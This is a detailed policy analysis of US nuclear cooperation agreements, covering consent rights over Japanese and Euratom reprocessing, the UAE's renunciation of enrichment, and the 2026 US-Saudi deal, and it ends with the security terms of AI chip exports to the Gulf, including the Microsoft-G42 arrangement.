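Japan needs US consent to move the fuel abroad or open it, whether it sends the fuel to France for reprocessing or reprocesses it at home. Once a plant has separated the plutonium, Japan can keep it only in a facility that both governments have accepted. A store holding two kilograms or more must have vetted staff, and guards in close contact with armed or other response forces. Japan needs US agreement again to make the plutonium into new fuel, but not to load that fuel into a reactor. US rights also cover the new plutonium that the reactor produces.

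Material leaves the agreement only if Japan transfers it abroad with consent, if the IAEA finds that it is used up, too diluted to matter or practically irrecoverable, or if the two governments agree to release it. Ending the agreement would not release it, because the consent rights, the ban on military use and the right of return survive termination.

All these rights depend on a link to American goods. The nine criteria leave a partner free to enrich or reprocess if neither the material nor the plant is connected to the agreement, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) points out. International inspectors may therefore monitor an enrichment plant that the United States cannot veto. The UAE closed this gap by giving up both enrichment and reprocessing.

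### Whose plutonium is it?

Power companies buy fuel from several countries, and nobody can tell which country's uranium a given gram of plutonium came from, so governments assign its origin by bookkeeping.

If the reactor is American, all the plutonium it makes comes under the consent rights, whoever supplied the fuel. In the agreement with Japan, the definition of equipment covers major parts too, such as pressure vessels and primary coolant pumps. If only the fuel is American, the rights cover a proportional share:

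plutonium under US consent = all plutonium made × (US-supplied material ÷ all nuclear material used)

A reactor of non-American design might hold 80 tonnes of fuel, 20 of them American, and make 200 kilograms of plutonium in a year. Because a quarter of the fuel is American, the United States would have a say over a quarter of the plutonium, or 50 kilograms. If those 50 kilograms went into new fuel, the same calculation would apply to the plutonium that fuel made.

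The Euratom agreement names three accounting principles: proportionality, fungibility and equivalence. Fungibility means that equal amounts of the same kind of material are interchangeable. Equivalence prevents a holder from meeting its obligations with poorer material than it received. With these rules, operators don't have to track individual atoms, which would be impossible. For the duties of peaceful use, safeguards and physical security, Euratom does not have to separately track plutonium produced from American fuel in a non-American reactor. However, any non-American reactor that later burns this plutonium must operate only for peaceful purposes.

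A batch can also carry obligations to more than one supplier, for example if one country mined the uranium and another enriched it. In such cases, the Japanese agreement lets Japan and the United States agree that another supplier with equivalent rights will exercise them. The two governments also exchange inventories once a year, so each can compare the other's figures with its own.

### From signature to shipment

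The State Department negotiates a 123 agreement. The Energy Department must concur, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the exports, gives its views. The State Department also writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which includes a classified annex and analyses whether the agreement's text meets each criterion. The president must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote US security and not put it at unreasonable risk.

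Congress has 90 days to review any agreement that covers reactor fuel or a reactor above five thermal megawatts, a threshold far below the size of a power station. The first 30 days are for consultation with the foreign affairs committees of both houses, and the other 60 are for hearings and a possible vote. Weekends count, but days when either house has formally adjourned for more than three days do not. The count restarts if Congress adjourns for good at the end of its two-year term. The Trump administration sent Congress its agreement with Saudi Arabia in August 2026 (ABC News, *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, 2026). In early December, AGSI expected it to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

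An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect unless both houses of Congress pass a joint resolution against it, which the president who submitted the agreement can veto. Until 1985, Congress could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision had put the constitutionality of such congressional vetoes in doubt.

The president may exempt an agreement from any criterion that would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or endanger US security. Since 1985, both houses of Congress have had to approve an exempted agreement, so it cannot take effect if Congress does not act. Administrations therefore have good reason to insist that an agreement's text meets every criterion. No agreement in force relies on such an exemption. India could not meet the full-scope requirement, but Congress dealt with that through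 a separate law in 2006 and approved the agreement in 2008.

The nine criteria do not mention the Additional Protocol, but the defence authorisation law for 2020 added a requirement concerning it. If a government is not implementing a protocol, the president must send Congress a report justifying the agreement and wait 90 days before submitting the assessment statement. The requirement does not apply to governments that already had an agreement in June 2019, including Argentina and Brazil, the only current partners without a protocol.

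Even after all this, a company needs an export licence from the NRC before it can ship anything. The NRC checks safeguards, physical security and consent rights again for each export. If it finds that an export does not meet the requirements, the president can still authorise it, subject to another review by Congress. The government must also stop all exports to a partner if it finds, for example, that the partner has materially violated the agreement or helped another state acquire nuclear weapons, although the president can waive this too.

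### Asking each time, or once in thirty years

Section 123 requires US approval for reprocessing but does not specify how often the recipient must ask. Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out how the United States gives that approval. The energy secretary must publish a notice and report to Congress, then wait at least 15 days. For plants that had not reprocessed fuel before the 1978 Act, the secretaries of state and energy must also find that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. This test is demanding for separated plutonium, because a state that takes it has already done the slow and conspicuous work of reprocessing.

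Japan used to need US permission case by case. A 1968 pact required it for running any reprocessing plant and for sending used fuel to Britain or France, Associated Press (1987) reported. The two countries even held talks on the operation of Japan's own plant at Tokai, according to a joint text in the United Nations Treaty Series. Japan made the first request under the 1978 rules in August 1978, to ship used fuel to the United Kingdom, and the United States approved it.

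In 1984 and 1985 the United States agreed to looser terms with Sweden, Norway and Finland. It gave each country advance consent, lasting 30 years, to send used fuel to named plants in Britain and France. The countries still needed US approval to bring home the plutonium recovered from that fuel. Three members of Congress and six public interest groups sued, but a federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether advance consent was lawful.

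The 1988 arrangement with Japan removed the second request as well. For the life of the agreement, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel in its own listed plants, or send it to Europe and take back the plutonium. It could also add future Japanese plants to the list. When Japan's parliament ratified the agreement in May 1988, the plan was to fly 25 tons of reprocessed fuel home over 20 years, nonstop over the North Pole to avoid American airspace, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American consent to shipments by sea took effect that October.

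GAO concluded that the arrangement met neither the criteria on retransfer and reprocessing nor the timely warning standard. A majority of each foreign affairs committee had objected, the secretary of defense opposed the agreement, and the NRC did not support it. According to the assessment statement that accompanied the agreement, Congress kept its oversight because it had 90 days to examine an agreement but only 15 to examine a single request. GAO replied that this one approval could last 30 years. It suggested a compromise in which the agreement would set the conditions for reprocessing and officials would approve each request quickly. Congress did not block the agreement, and it entered into force that July.

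The administration had a reasonable argument about the wording, since the Act does not forbid advance consent, as GAO conceded. GAO's argument about the effect was stronger, because nobody can judge how much warning there will be of a diversion from a plant that has not been built. The dispute continued after the agreement's initial term ended. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, examined whether such consents were lawful and called the policy one of the most controversial under the Act.

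Euratom received similar treatment in an agreement that took effect in 1996. The differences between the systems are easiest to see side by side.

| What happens | Case-by-case consent | Japan from 1988 | Euratom from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient wants to reprocess at home | It asks each time | It may use any listed plant | It may use any listed plant |
| It opens a new reprocessing plant | It asks for approval | It notifies the United States, which can only acknowledge the notice | Same as Japan |
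| It wants to store separated plutonium | The United States approves the place | It may use listed places | It keeps its own list, subject to agreed security standards |
| The United States wants to stop reprocessing | It refuses the next request | It may suspend consent only in extreme cases | It may suspend consent only in extreme cases, on objective evidence |

The Euratom text gives examples of what counts as extreme, including a nuclear explosion by a member state without nuclear weapons, a material breach of the NPT and a war that threatens the plants. Only the president can decide to suspend approval, and differences over fuel policy or a wish for commercial advantage are not valid grounds. President Clinton described a much lower threshold for suspension to Congress. His message, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses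 of Nuclear Energy* (1995), says the United States may suspend its approval if the activity no longer meets the criteria in US law.

Clinton justified the advance consent by citing Euratom's non-proliferation record, its advanced industry and the fact that its members were "close allies or close friends". The record bears directly on the risk of diversion, and the other two reasons less so. A country with a clean record but a small industry and no alliance could therefore fairly ask why it must apply for consent each time.

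India's terms fall between the two systems. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) groups India with Japan and Euratom as holders of "blanket consent". But India had to agree to build a new reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards before it could use the consent, and a 2010 arrangement covers only two such plants. Any further plants would need a new arrangement, which would go before Congress.

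Advance consent becomes less secure once an agreement's initial term ends. Since July 2018, either side has been able to end the Japanese agreement on six months' notice. Associated Press (2018) judged that this made Japan's nuclear programme more susceptible to US policy, and quoted Japan's foreign minister as saying that the country must reduce its plutonium stockpile to keep the pact stable. Washington had expressed concern about the stockpile and got that promise without refusing any shipments. Euratom's agreement passed its 30-year mark in April 2026 and now continues in five-year periods. Either side can withdraw only at the end of a period, with six months' notice.

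### What binds the United States

The nine criteria place duties on the partner, and the United States takes on only the duties that the partner can negotiate in return. Japan and Euratom negotiated substantial commitments, under which material that either sends to the United States must not be used for explosives or military purposes and must be covered by the US safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

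That agreement is narrower than full-scope safeguards. The United States lets the IAEA inspect any facility except those with direct national security significance, and the agency chooses which of the eligible facilities to visit. If Japanese-supplied material is going to a facility that the agency has not chosen, Japan can ask the United States to put an equal amount of material, at least as rich in fissionable isotopes, under inspection elsewhere. The United States must also send Japan a yearly report on such material at each facility.

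Either party may also demand its goods back if it pays fair market value, but the triggers differ. The United States may do so if Japan explodes any nuclear device, while Japan may do so only if the United States explodes a device made with items or material covered by the agreement. An ordinary American weapons test would not count. The Euratom agreement treats Britain, then a member, and France the same way as the United States, so the narrower trigger applies to nuclear-weapon states whether they are buying or selling.

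Some of the reciprocity has little practical effect. Clinton told Congress that both sides had accepted the controls on reprocessing "on a reciprocal basis". The annex of reprocessing plants lists sites in France and the United Kingdom for Euratom and "None" for the United States.

Recipients may care most about supply. The United States confirmed to Japan that it would take "necessary and feasible" steps to ensure a reliable supply of nuclear fuel, which is more than a 123 agreement alone offers. But the Japanese agreement does not include failure to supply among the breaches that allow a party to end cooperation or demand its goods back. Euratom, by contrast, may suspend or terminate its agreement if the United States materially breaches it by preventing the trade it provides for, or suspends US consent to reprocessing for less serious reasons than the text allows.

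## Giving up a capability as the price: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Most of the terms described so far leave a recipient free to build what it likes, as long as inspectors can watch and the supplier can object to certain uses of its goods. In 2009 the UAE accepted a limit on what it could build, promising the United States that it would have no enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory, whoever supplied the equipment. Saudi Arabia refused to make that promise through more than a decade of talks, and in July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it anyway.

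### Being watched and going without

A state under inspection can lawfully own an enrichment plant. If it later expels the inspectors, it keeps the plant and the people who know how to run it. A state that has given up enrichment would have to build one before it could enrich uranium. Its promise also makes the inspectors' work simpler, because any enrichment plant they find would break the promise, whatever the plant is for.

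For the recipient, giving up a capability is usually a bigger sacrifice than accepting inspections. Inspections take up staff time and may expose commercial secrets, but the plants keep running. A country that renounces enrichment must rely on foreign plants to enrich its reactor fuel, and it loses the option of moving quickly towards a bomb. Even a government that does not want a bomb may value that option if it has a hostile neighbour.

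Inspectors still have to check that the state keeps its promise. Centrifuges fit into small or underground sites, as the Arms Control Association (2026) notes in a critique of the Saudi agreement, so inspectors who visit only declared plants could miss a secret one. The "gold standard" therefore usually means that the recipient both renounces enrichment and reprocessing and accepts the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look beyond the declared plants. Strictly, the term covers only the renunciation, but members of Congress often use it for both commitments. The UAE used the phrase about itself on the day it signed, according to the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009).

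Of the 26 agreements the United States has in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Carnegie Endowment). Vietnam renounced enrichment only in the nonbinding preamble to its agreement (*The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, Foreign Policy Research Institute).

### The UAE's promise

The Bush administration signed a first version of the UAE agreement in January 2009, and the Obama administration signed a new one on 21 May. The new version entered into force on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

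Under Article 7 of its agreement with the United States, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". These are defined to include enrichment and reprocessing plants, as well as plants that produce heavy water or make fuel containing plutonium. The article also bans activities "relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, presumably including laboratory research.

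Unlike a consent right, the ban applies even if no American goods are involved. But the article applies only within the UAE, so it does not prevent the country from buying a share of an enrichment plant elsewhere.

The agreement runs for 30 years, to December 2039, but the promise in Article 7 may last much longer. It applies as long as any material or equipment controlled by the agreement remains in the UAE, unless both governments agree that the item is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. Fuel made in an American factory would still count after it was used, and power stations often store used fuel for decades.

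If the UAE broke the promise, the United States could stop cooperating, demand its goods back, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It would first have to consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if not, try to give the UAE time to correct it.

Unlike most such agreements, this one also lets the United States require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement out of the country in "exceptional circumstances" of proliferation concern. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards in the UAE, American inspectors can take over until the agency returns, although the UAE must find the individual inspectors acceptable.

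It is unclear how much of this the United States extracted. The UAE had already announced in a March 2008 policy paper that it would renounce enrichment and reprocessing and rely on foreign fuel. President Obama told Congress that Article 7 turned this policy into a legal obligation. In testimony reproduced by the Acronym Institute, an American official described the UAE as having "concluded that indigenous fuel cycle capabilities are not needed". The UAE may well have written the policy paper with negotiations with Washington in mind. Still, in the agreement it mainly gave up the freedom to reverse that policy.

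### What the UAE received

The agreement opened the way for American companies to sell the UAE reactors, parts and low-enriched fuel. The most useful commitment to a country that can't enrich uranium is a reliable supply of fuel, but the United States promised only to "endeavor" to take whatever steps were "necessary and feasible", including exporting fuel on time. The two governments also agreed to consider the UAE's renunciation when deciding how much fuel the country may hold, which gives the UAE an argument for keeping a larger reserve.

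The UAE also received advance permission to send used fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing. It would need separate American agreement to bring any recovered plutonium home.

The UAE also secured a US promise that its terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those given to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. According to Obama's message, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the negotiators took the idea from a 1981 agreement with Egypt. The request was sensible because, without such a promise, the first country in the region to accept strict terms would be worse off than a neighbour that waited for easier ones.

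But the promise does not cancel Article 7 if a neighbour gets better terms. Either side may ask for a review at any time, and both must agree to any amendment. The UAE could ask to be released from Article 7 and would have a strong case, but the United States could still refuse or offer a smaller concession.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the UAE had asked to renegotiate. Menton and the Arms Control Association, both writing in September, treat renegotiation as an option for the UAE. The UAE had little reason to hurry, since the Saudi agreement was not yet in force. The United States and the UAE might also disagree about what equal terms would mean. Saudi Arabia has obtained a procedure that may lead to an enrichment plant, so the United States could offer the UAE the same procedure and say that it had kept its word.

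### Saudi Arabia keeps the option

Saudi Arabia has one completed research reactor, not yet fueled, and plans to build two large power reactors at Duwaiheen, near its borders with Qatar and the UAE. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle". That would include enriched uranium for export, although an IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency report describes known Saudi ore deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

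The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed on 22 July, the day President Trump announced it. Like the UAE's agreement, it would last 30 years. The Arms Control Association quotes the main passages of the text and describes how Saudi Arabia could come to enrich uranium.

Once the agreement is in force, the two countries will begin a two-year "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study". They will examine whether enrichment could make commercial sense in either country, which American technologies might suit a Saudi plant, what proliferation risks these technologies carry and whether the IAEA could safeguard them. After the study, uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched "if the parties agree in writing". Any plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent uranium-235, which is enough for ordinary reactor fuel.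 Enriching beyond that, up to 20 percent, would require a second study. Reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer.

Every 123 agreement must include a similar requirement for American consent, and the UAE's is in Article 6. But the Saudi text has no equivalent of the UAE's Article 7, and it describes in some detail how the United States might come to give that consent. Menton notes that it "establishes a potential future pathway to cooperation on uranium enrichment", although it does not oblige the United States to supply the technology. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

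Trump seemed to rule out enrichment entirely. "There will be no enrichment of material!" he posted, and his ambassador to the United Nations repeated the point, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026). Nothing in the deal's public text supports him. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that the enrichment option was integral to the deal, since the White House had told Congress the previous autumn that it was negotiating special safeguards for sensitive fuel-cycle plants. The White House's report to Congress named enrichment among the areas of "potential nuclear cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. Wright said he saw no near-term reason for enrichment in a country without a reactor, which is more consistent with the text.

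Two confidential letters accompany the agreement. Under them, according to press reports, an American company or agency would build and run any enrichment plant as a "black box", keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study's conclusion was against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself or with another supplier after ten years. If so, Saudi Arabia did give something up, but only for a time. The special safeguards would presumably not cover what it built afterwards.

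### Who can look where

Saudi Arabia already has full-scope safeguards, but until 2024 it kept an outdated arrangement for states with very little nuclear material, despite repeated IAEA requests to replace it. The UAE had a similar arrangement and had to end it before the United States would license any exports. For checks beyond full-scope safeguards, the United States accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry out the agreement, but its Board of Governors must first approve it, and the agreement must be in place before any nuclear cooperation begins.

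The bilateral agreement relies on a list of "covered sites". All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing that Saudi Arabia carries out under the nuclear agreement, and all related research, must take place at one of them. Saudi Arabia has to describe each building and what happens there, report its nuclear imports from the United States and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must supply this information within 180 days and update it every year. Inspectors can visit a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can take environmental samples at particular locations.

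These are real additions to ordinary safeguards. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called them "added layers of very stringent verification". But the bilateral agreement covers only what is on a list, while the Additional Protocol covers the whole country. The comparison below draws on the Arms Control Association's analysis of the text and its November 2026 brief. The association opposes the deal, but its reading of the provisions is close to that of Menton, who writes in a more neutral tone.

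| What inspectors want to do | Under the Additional Protocol | Under the US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a place the state has not declared | They can request access to settle a question | They have no assured access |
| Visit research sites without nuclear material, such as a centrifuge workshop | They can | They can only if the site is on the covered list |
| Visit uranium mines and mills | They can | They have no access to those Saudi Arabia runs alone |
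| Test air, soil or water over a wide area for traces of secret work | The protocol provides for it | The agreement does not |

Suppose satellite images lead the IAEA to suspect that a new workshop makes centrifuge parts. If the workshop is in the UAE, the agency can ask to enter, and the government has a legal duty to respond. If it is in Saudi Arabia and has no connection to the United States, it is not a covered site. The U.S. and Saudi governments must "immediately consult" the agency when a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, and that consultation may lead to a visit to the workshop. But Saudi Arabia could apparently refuse the visit without breaking the agreement.

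The administration's own assessment of the agreement mentions reports of a plant, allegedly built with Chinese help, that processes uranium ore, and of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al-Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia has denied the first report and declined to comment on the second. There is no evidence that it has broken its obligations under the NPT. The Additional Protocol helps inspectors to settle reports like these, which would also help Saudi Arabia if the reports are wrong.

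According to the assessment, the special safeguards give "added confidence" against the diversion of material. That is fair, but diversion only covers material taken from plants that inspectors know about. Iraq did its most worrying work outside such plants, which is largely why governments wrote the Additional Protocol.

### Better than no deal?

Supporters of the agreement say the gold standard is a misleading benchmark because 24 of the 26 agreements in force don't meet it. Menton accepts this, but it answers only part of the complaint, because US administrations since George W. Bush's have required partners to accept the Additional Protocol even when not asking for a ban on enrichment. All partners except Argentina and Brazil have accepted the protocol. Wright said that only two had, apparently confusing it with the enrichment ban.

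A better defence of the deal is that Saudi Arabia might have bought its reactors elsewhere if the United States had held out for an Additional Protocol, which could have left the IAEA with less access than the bilateral agreement offers. Saudi Arabia had already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. Nuclear Suppliers Group rules allowed any of them to sell a reactor to a country with full-scope safeguards, even one without an Additional Protocol. The Biden administration had also looked for a way round Saudi resistance, which suggests that further American insistence would have achieved little.

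The argument works less well for enrichment. Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia but have not supplied it with enrichment technology. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's non-binding guidelines, they should not do so unless the buyer has an Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement. Russia also has a commercial reason to refuse, since Rosatom likes to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute still thinks that if Saudi Arabia wants enrichment soon, it is more likely to turn to Russia or China, as it turned to China for missile production. But its reason is that American industry can't deliver an enrichment plant soon, which would remain true even if the United States agreed to Saudi enrichment.

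The administration's other main argument is commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership", and Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. Robert Einhorn, a former senior State Department official quoted in ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*, thinks the agreement could help revive the American nuclear industry and deny Russia and China "a strategically important role".

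There are good reasons to doubt the sums. A qualified supplier can be any company that both governments accept, so it need not be American. Reporting on one of the confidential letters suggests that Saudi Arabia may choose foreign firms if they offer better terms. They may well do so, because American reactors are likely to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. Even the newest reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant, use reactor vessels and steam generators made in South Korea. The Bush administration made similar promises about India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the two countries finalised their nuclear agreement in 2008.

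The commercial doubts matter for security too. The special safeguards apply only where Saudi Arabia works with the United States, so the fewer American contracts it signs, the less of its programme they cover. A Russian-built, Russian-fuelled reactor would come under full-scope safeguards only. The Additional Protocol, if Saudi Arabia adopted it, would apply regardless of who won the contract. The deal's supporters are therefore relying on American companies to win contracts for the sake of inspections as well as profits.

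Opponents worry most about enrichment because of what Saudi leaders have said. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". In its assessment, the administration calls such statements "concerning" but points to Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to the NPT and the agreement's "strong nonproliferation terms". It also acknowledges that Saudi Arabia has no comprehensive export controls. The threat is conditional, and the crown prince said in the same interview that his country did not want a bomb. But the condition is a poor reason to allow enrichment, which would shorten the time he would need to carry out the threat.

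The reply is that the plant may never be built. Two years of study come first, and Menton finds it hard to imagine a commercial or security case for the project at present. Most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium, and the United States is short of enrichment capacity itself. Israel and the United States have bombed enrichment plants in Iran, so a Saudi plant might also be attacked. These points make the risk smaller, but they don't explain why the United States needed to take it. Useful knowledge could leak through the study itself, or through the information that Saudi regulators and the IAEA would need about a black-box plant. If relations broke down, Saudi Arabia could seize the plant.

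Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, expects other exporters to respond by "cut[ting] deals with their friends as well", according to CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times*. The United States itself pressed for the 2011 rule that ties enrichment exports to the Additional Protocol. The rule also allows exports to a buyer that, "pending this", is implementing other appropriate safeguards with the IAEA. The administration could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies, but "pending" implies that a protocol is coming, and Saudi Arabia has not promised one. The public assessment does not address whether the agreement qualifies.

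Iran is the most immediate case. It has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face. Trump has suggested that he wants it to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, and any serious agreement would also need the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could account for material missing since the bombing. Iranian negotiators can now point to Saudi Arabia, which has accepted neither. Iran would plausibly have found another reason to refuse, but the United States has made refusal easier to justify.

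### The Abraham Accords and the vote in Congress

On 23 July, the day after announcing the deal, Trump posted that it was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining the very respected and successful Abraham Accords", the 2020 agreements under which the UAE, Bahrain and others recognised Israel. The nuclear agreement does not mention the accords, and Trump had approved it a week earlier without any such condition.

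The administration then sent Congress the original text. The administration's letter is dated 24 August, and the Reuters report *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) also says August. AGSI's date of 24 July appears to be a slip.

White House officials say that the condition stands. Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them in public, but J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* cites sources in Saudi Arabia who reject the condition because the text was already final. Saudi Arabia has long said that it would recognise Israel only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state, which Israeli leaders oppose.

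The demand that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel differs from the others in this section, whatever its merits as diplomacy. Inspections and limits on enrichment reduce the danger that comes with nuclear technology. Recognising Israel would not help anyone track Saudi uranium, so that danger cannot justify making it a condition of sale.

Objections in Congress have come from both parties. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. As secretary of state, he co-signed the memorandum recommending an agreement that requires neither. Markey and another Democrat, Jeff Merkley, introduced a resolution against the agreement in October (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December they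 told reporters they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next. Zengerle thought the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both houses, and Trump could veto it if it did.

The agreement was therefore on course to enter into force later in December. But the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new Congress could make the agreement harder to carry out. It could, for instance, pass a law barring exports until Saudi Arabia adopted the Additional Protocol, much as an earlier Congress put conditions on nuclear exports to China. Trump could veto that law too.

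Even if Congress does not act, the agreement takes effect only after the two governments exchange diplomatic notes confirming that they have met the requirements, according to WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). Trump could hold back the American note until Saudi Arabia recognised Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement.

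## Terms written into AI chip deals with the Gulf

A nuclear 123 agreement starts from nine criteria in an American statute, and the finished text is public, but no statute sets out what a Gulf state must accept in return for AI chips. American officials have worked out those terms deal by deal since 2023, mostly in private, and the first detailed terms were in a contract between two companies.

### Why the chips needed a licence

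By 2023 the United States had banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the time, to China and Russia, but Chinese buyers could still find them on the black market. Lin, in *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, takes this as a sign that traders had bought the chips in other countries and resold them. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to sell some of these chips to certain other customers and regions, including "some countries in the Middle East". The filing, quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*, did not name the countries. Press reports that Lin cites gave resale to China as the reason for the requirement.

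In Abu Dhabi, resale was one worry and the obvious customer, G42, was another. The company was founded in 2018, and its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, and to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A US House committee found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

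Counting the chips in G42's data centres would not reveal whether a Chinese partner was using them, so American officials also looked into the company's suppliers, shareholdings and clients. The licence requirement let them press for changes, because exporters could not ship the chips until the Commerce Department approved, and the department could delay approval until the customer made those changes.

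### Microsoft's bargain with G42

After The New York Times reported on G42's Chinese connections in November 2023, G42 announced that it would cut ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times. The company promised to remove Huawei hardware from its systems, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

The sale only partly separated G42 from the investments. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Axios, a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took them over, so he still had an interest in both the company and the investments it had sold.

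In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join the board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. American officials allege that Huawei equipment exposes its users to Chinese espionage, which Huawei has long denied. If they are right, removing it makes a data centre full of American chips safer. It also moved a customer from a Chinese company to an American one, and Chhabra spoke openly of Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei.

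This condition covered equipment that the United States had never sold, much as full-scope safeguards cover a reactor that the recipient built at home. Unlike this condition, safeguards leave the reactor in place and subject it to inspection.

#### The assurance agreement

Microsoft and G42 put their security terms in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is between the two companies. Both governments advised on the text, and each company gave security assurances to its own government. But in May 2024 the United States and the UAE still had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

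Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement. In a November 2025 account of its business in the UAE, Microsoft says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really using a service. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models.

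If G42 broke this promise and let a Chinese firm train a model, Microsoft could impose a financial penalty. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could go to arbitration in London instead of a court in the UAE, and if it won, it could seize G42's assets in many countries. This arrangement addresses a supplier's worry about enforcing terms on another state's territory.

But Microsoft itself would have to bring the case, against a company that it partly owns and whose board includes Microsoft's president. Microsoft has some reason to be strict, since it needs American export licences for its business around the world. The US government is not a party to the contract, so its remedy would be to refuse the next licence.

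Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in Congress while drafting the agreement and changed the text in response. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, told Reuters in May 2024 that the executive branch had not yet given Congress a comprehensive briefing on it. If both accounts are accurate, Congress had learned about the security terms mainly from the company that would profit from the sale.

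McCaul also worried about a possible second phase of the deal, in which Microsoft might export model weights. Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that a technical solution was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with its own limits on who could enter.

#### The first licence

In September 2024, the Commerce Department approved a licence to export AI chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. The department did not publish the terms, but Axios learned some of them that December from people familiar with the deal.

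Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as well as anyone on BIS's list of restricted parties or under Treasury sanctions. For China, the ban covered people in the country, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also prohibited using the facility to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

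The Axios report is fairly detailed but leaves gaps. It describes the China rule in terms of where people are and whom they work for, so it isn't clear whether a Chinese citizen employed by an Emirati firm in Abu Dhabi could enter. It also mentions no ban on running finished models for Chinese customers. There may have been none, or the sources may not have brought it up.

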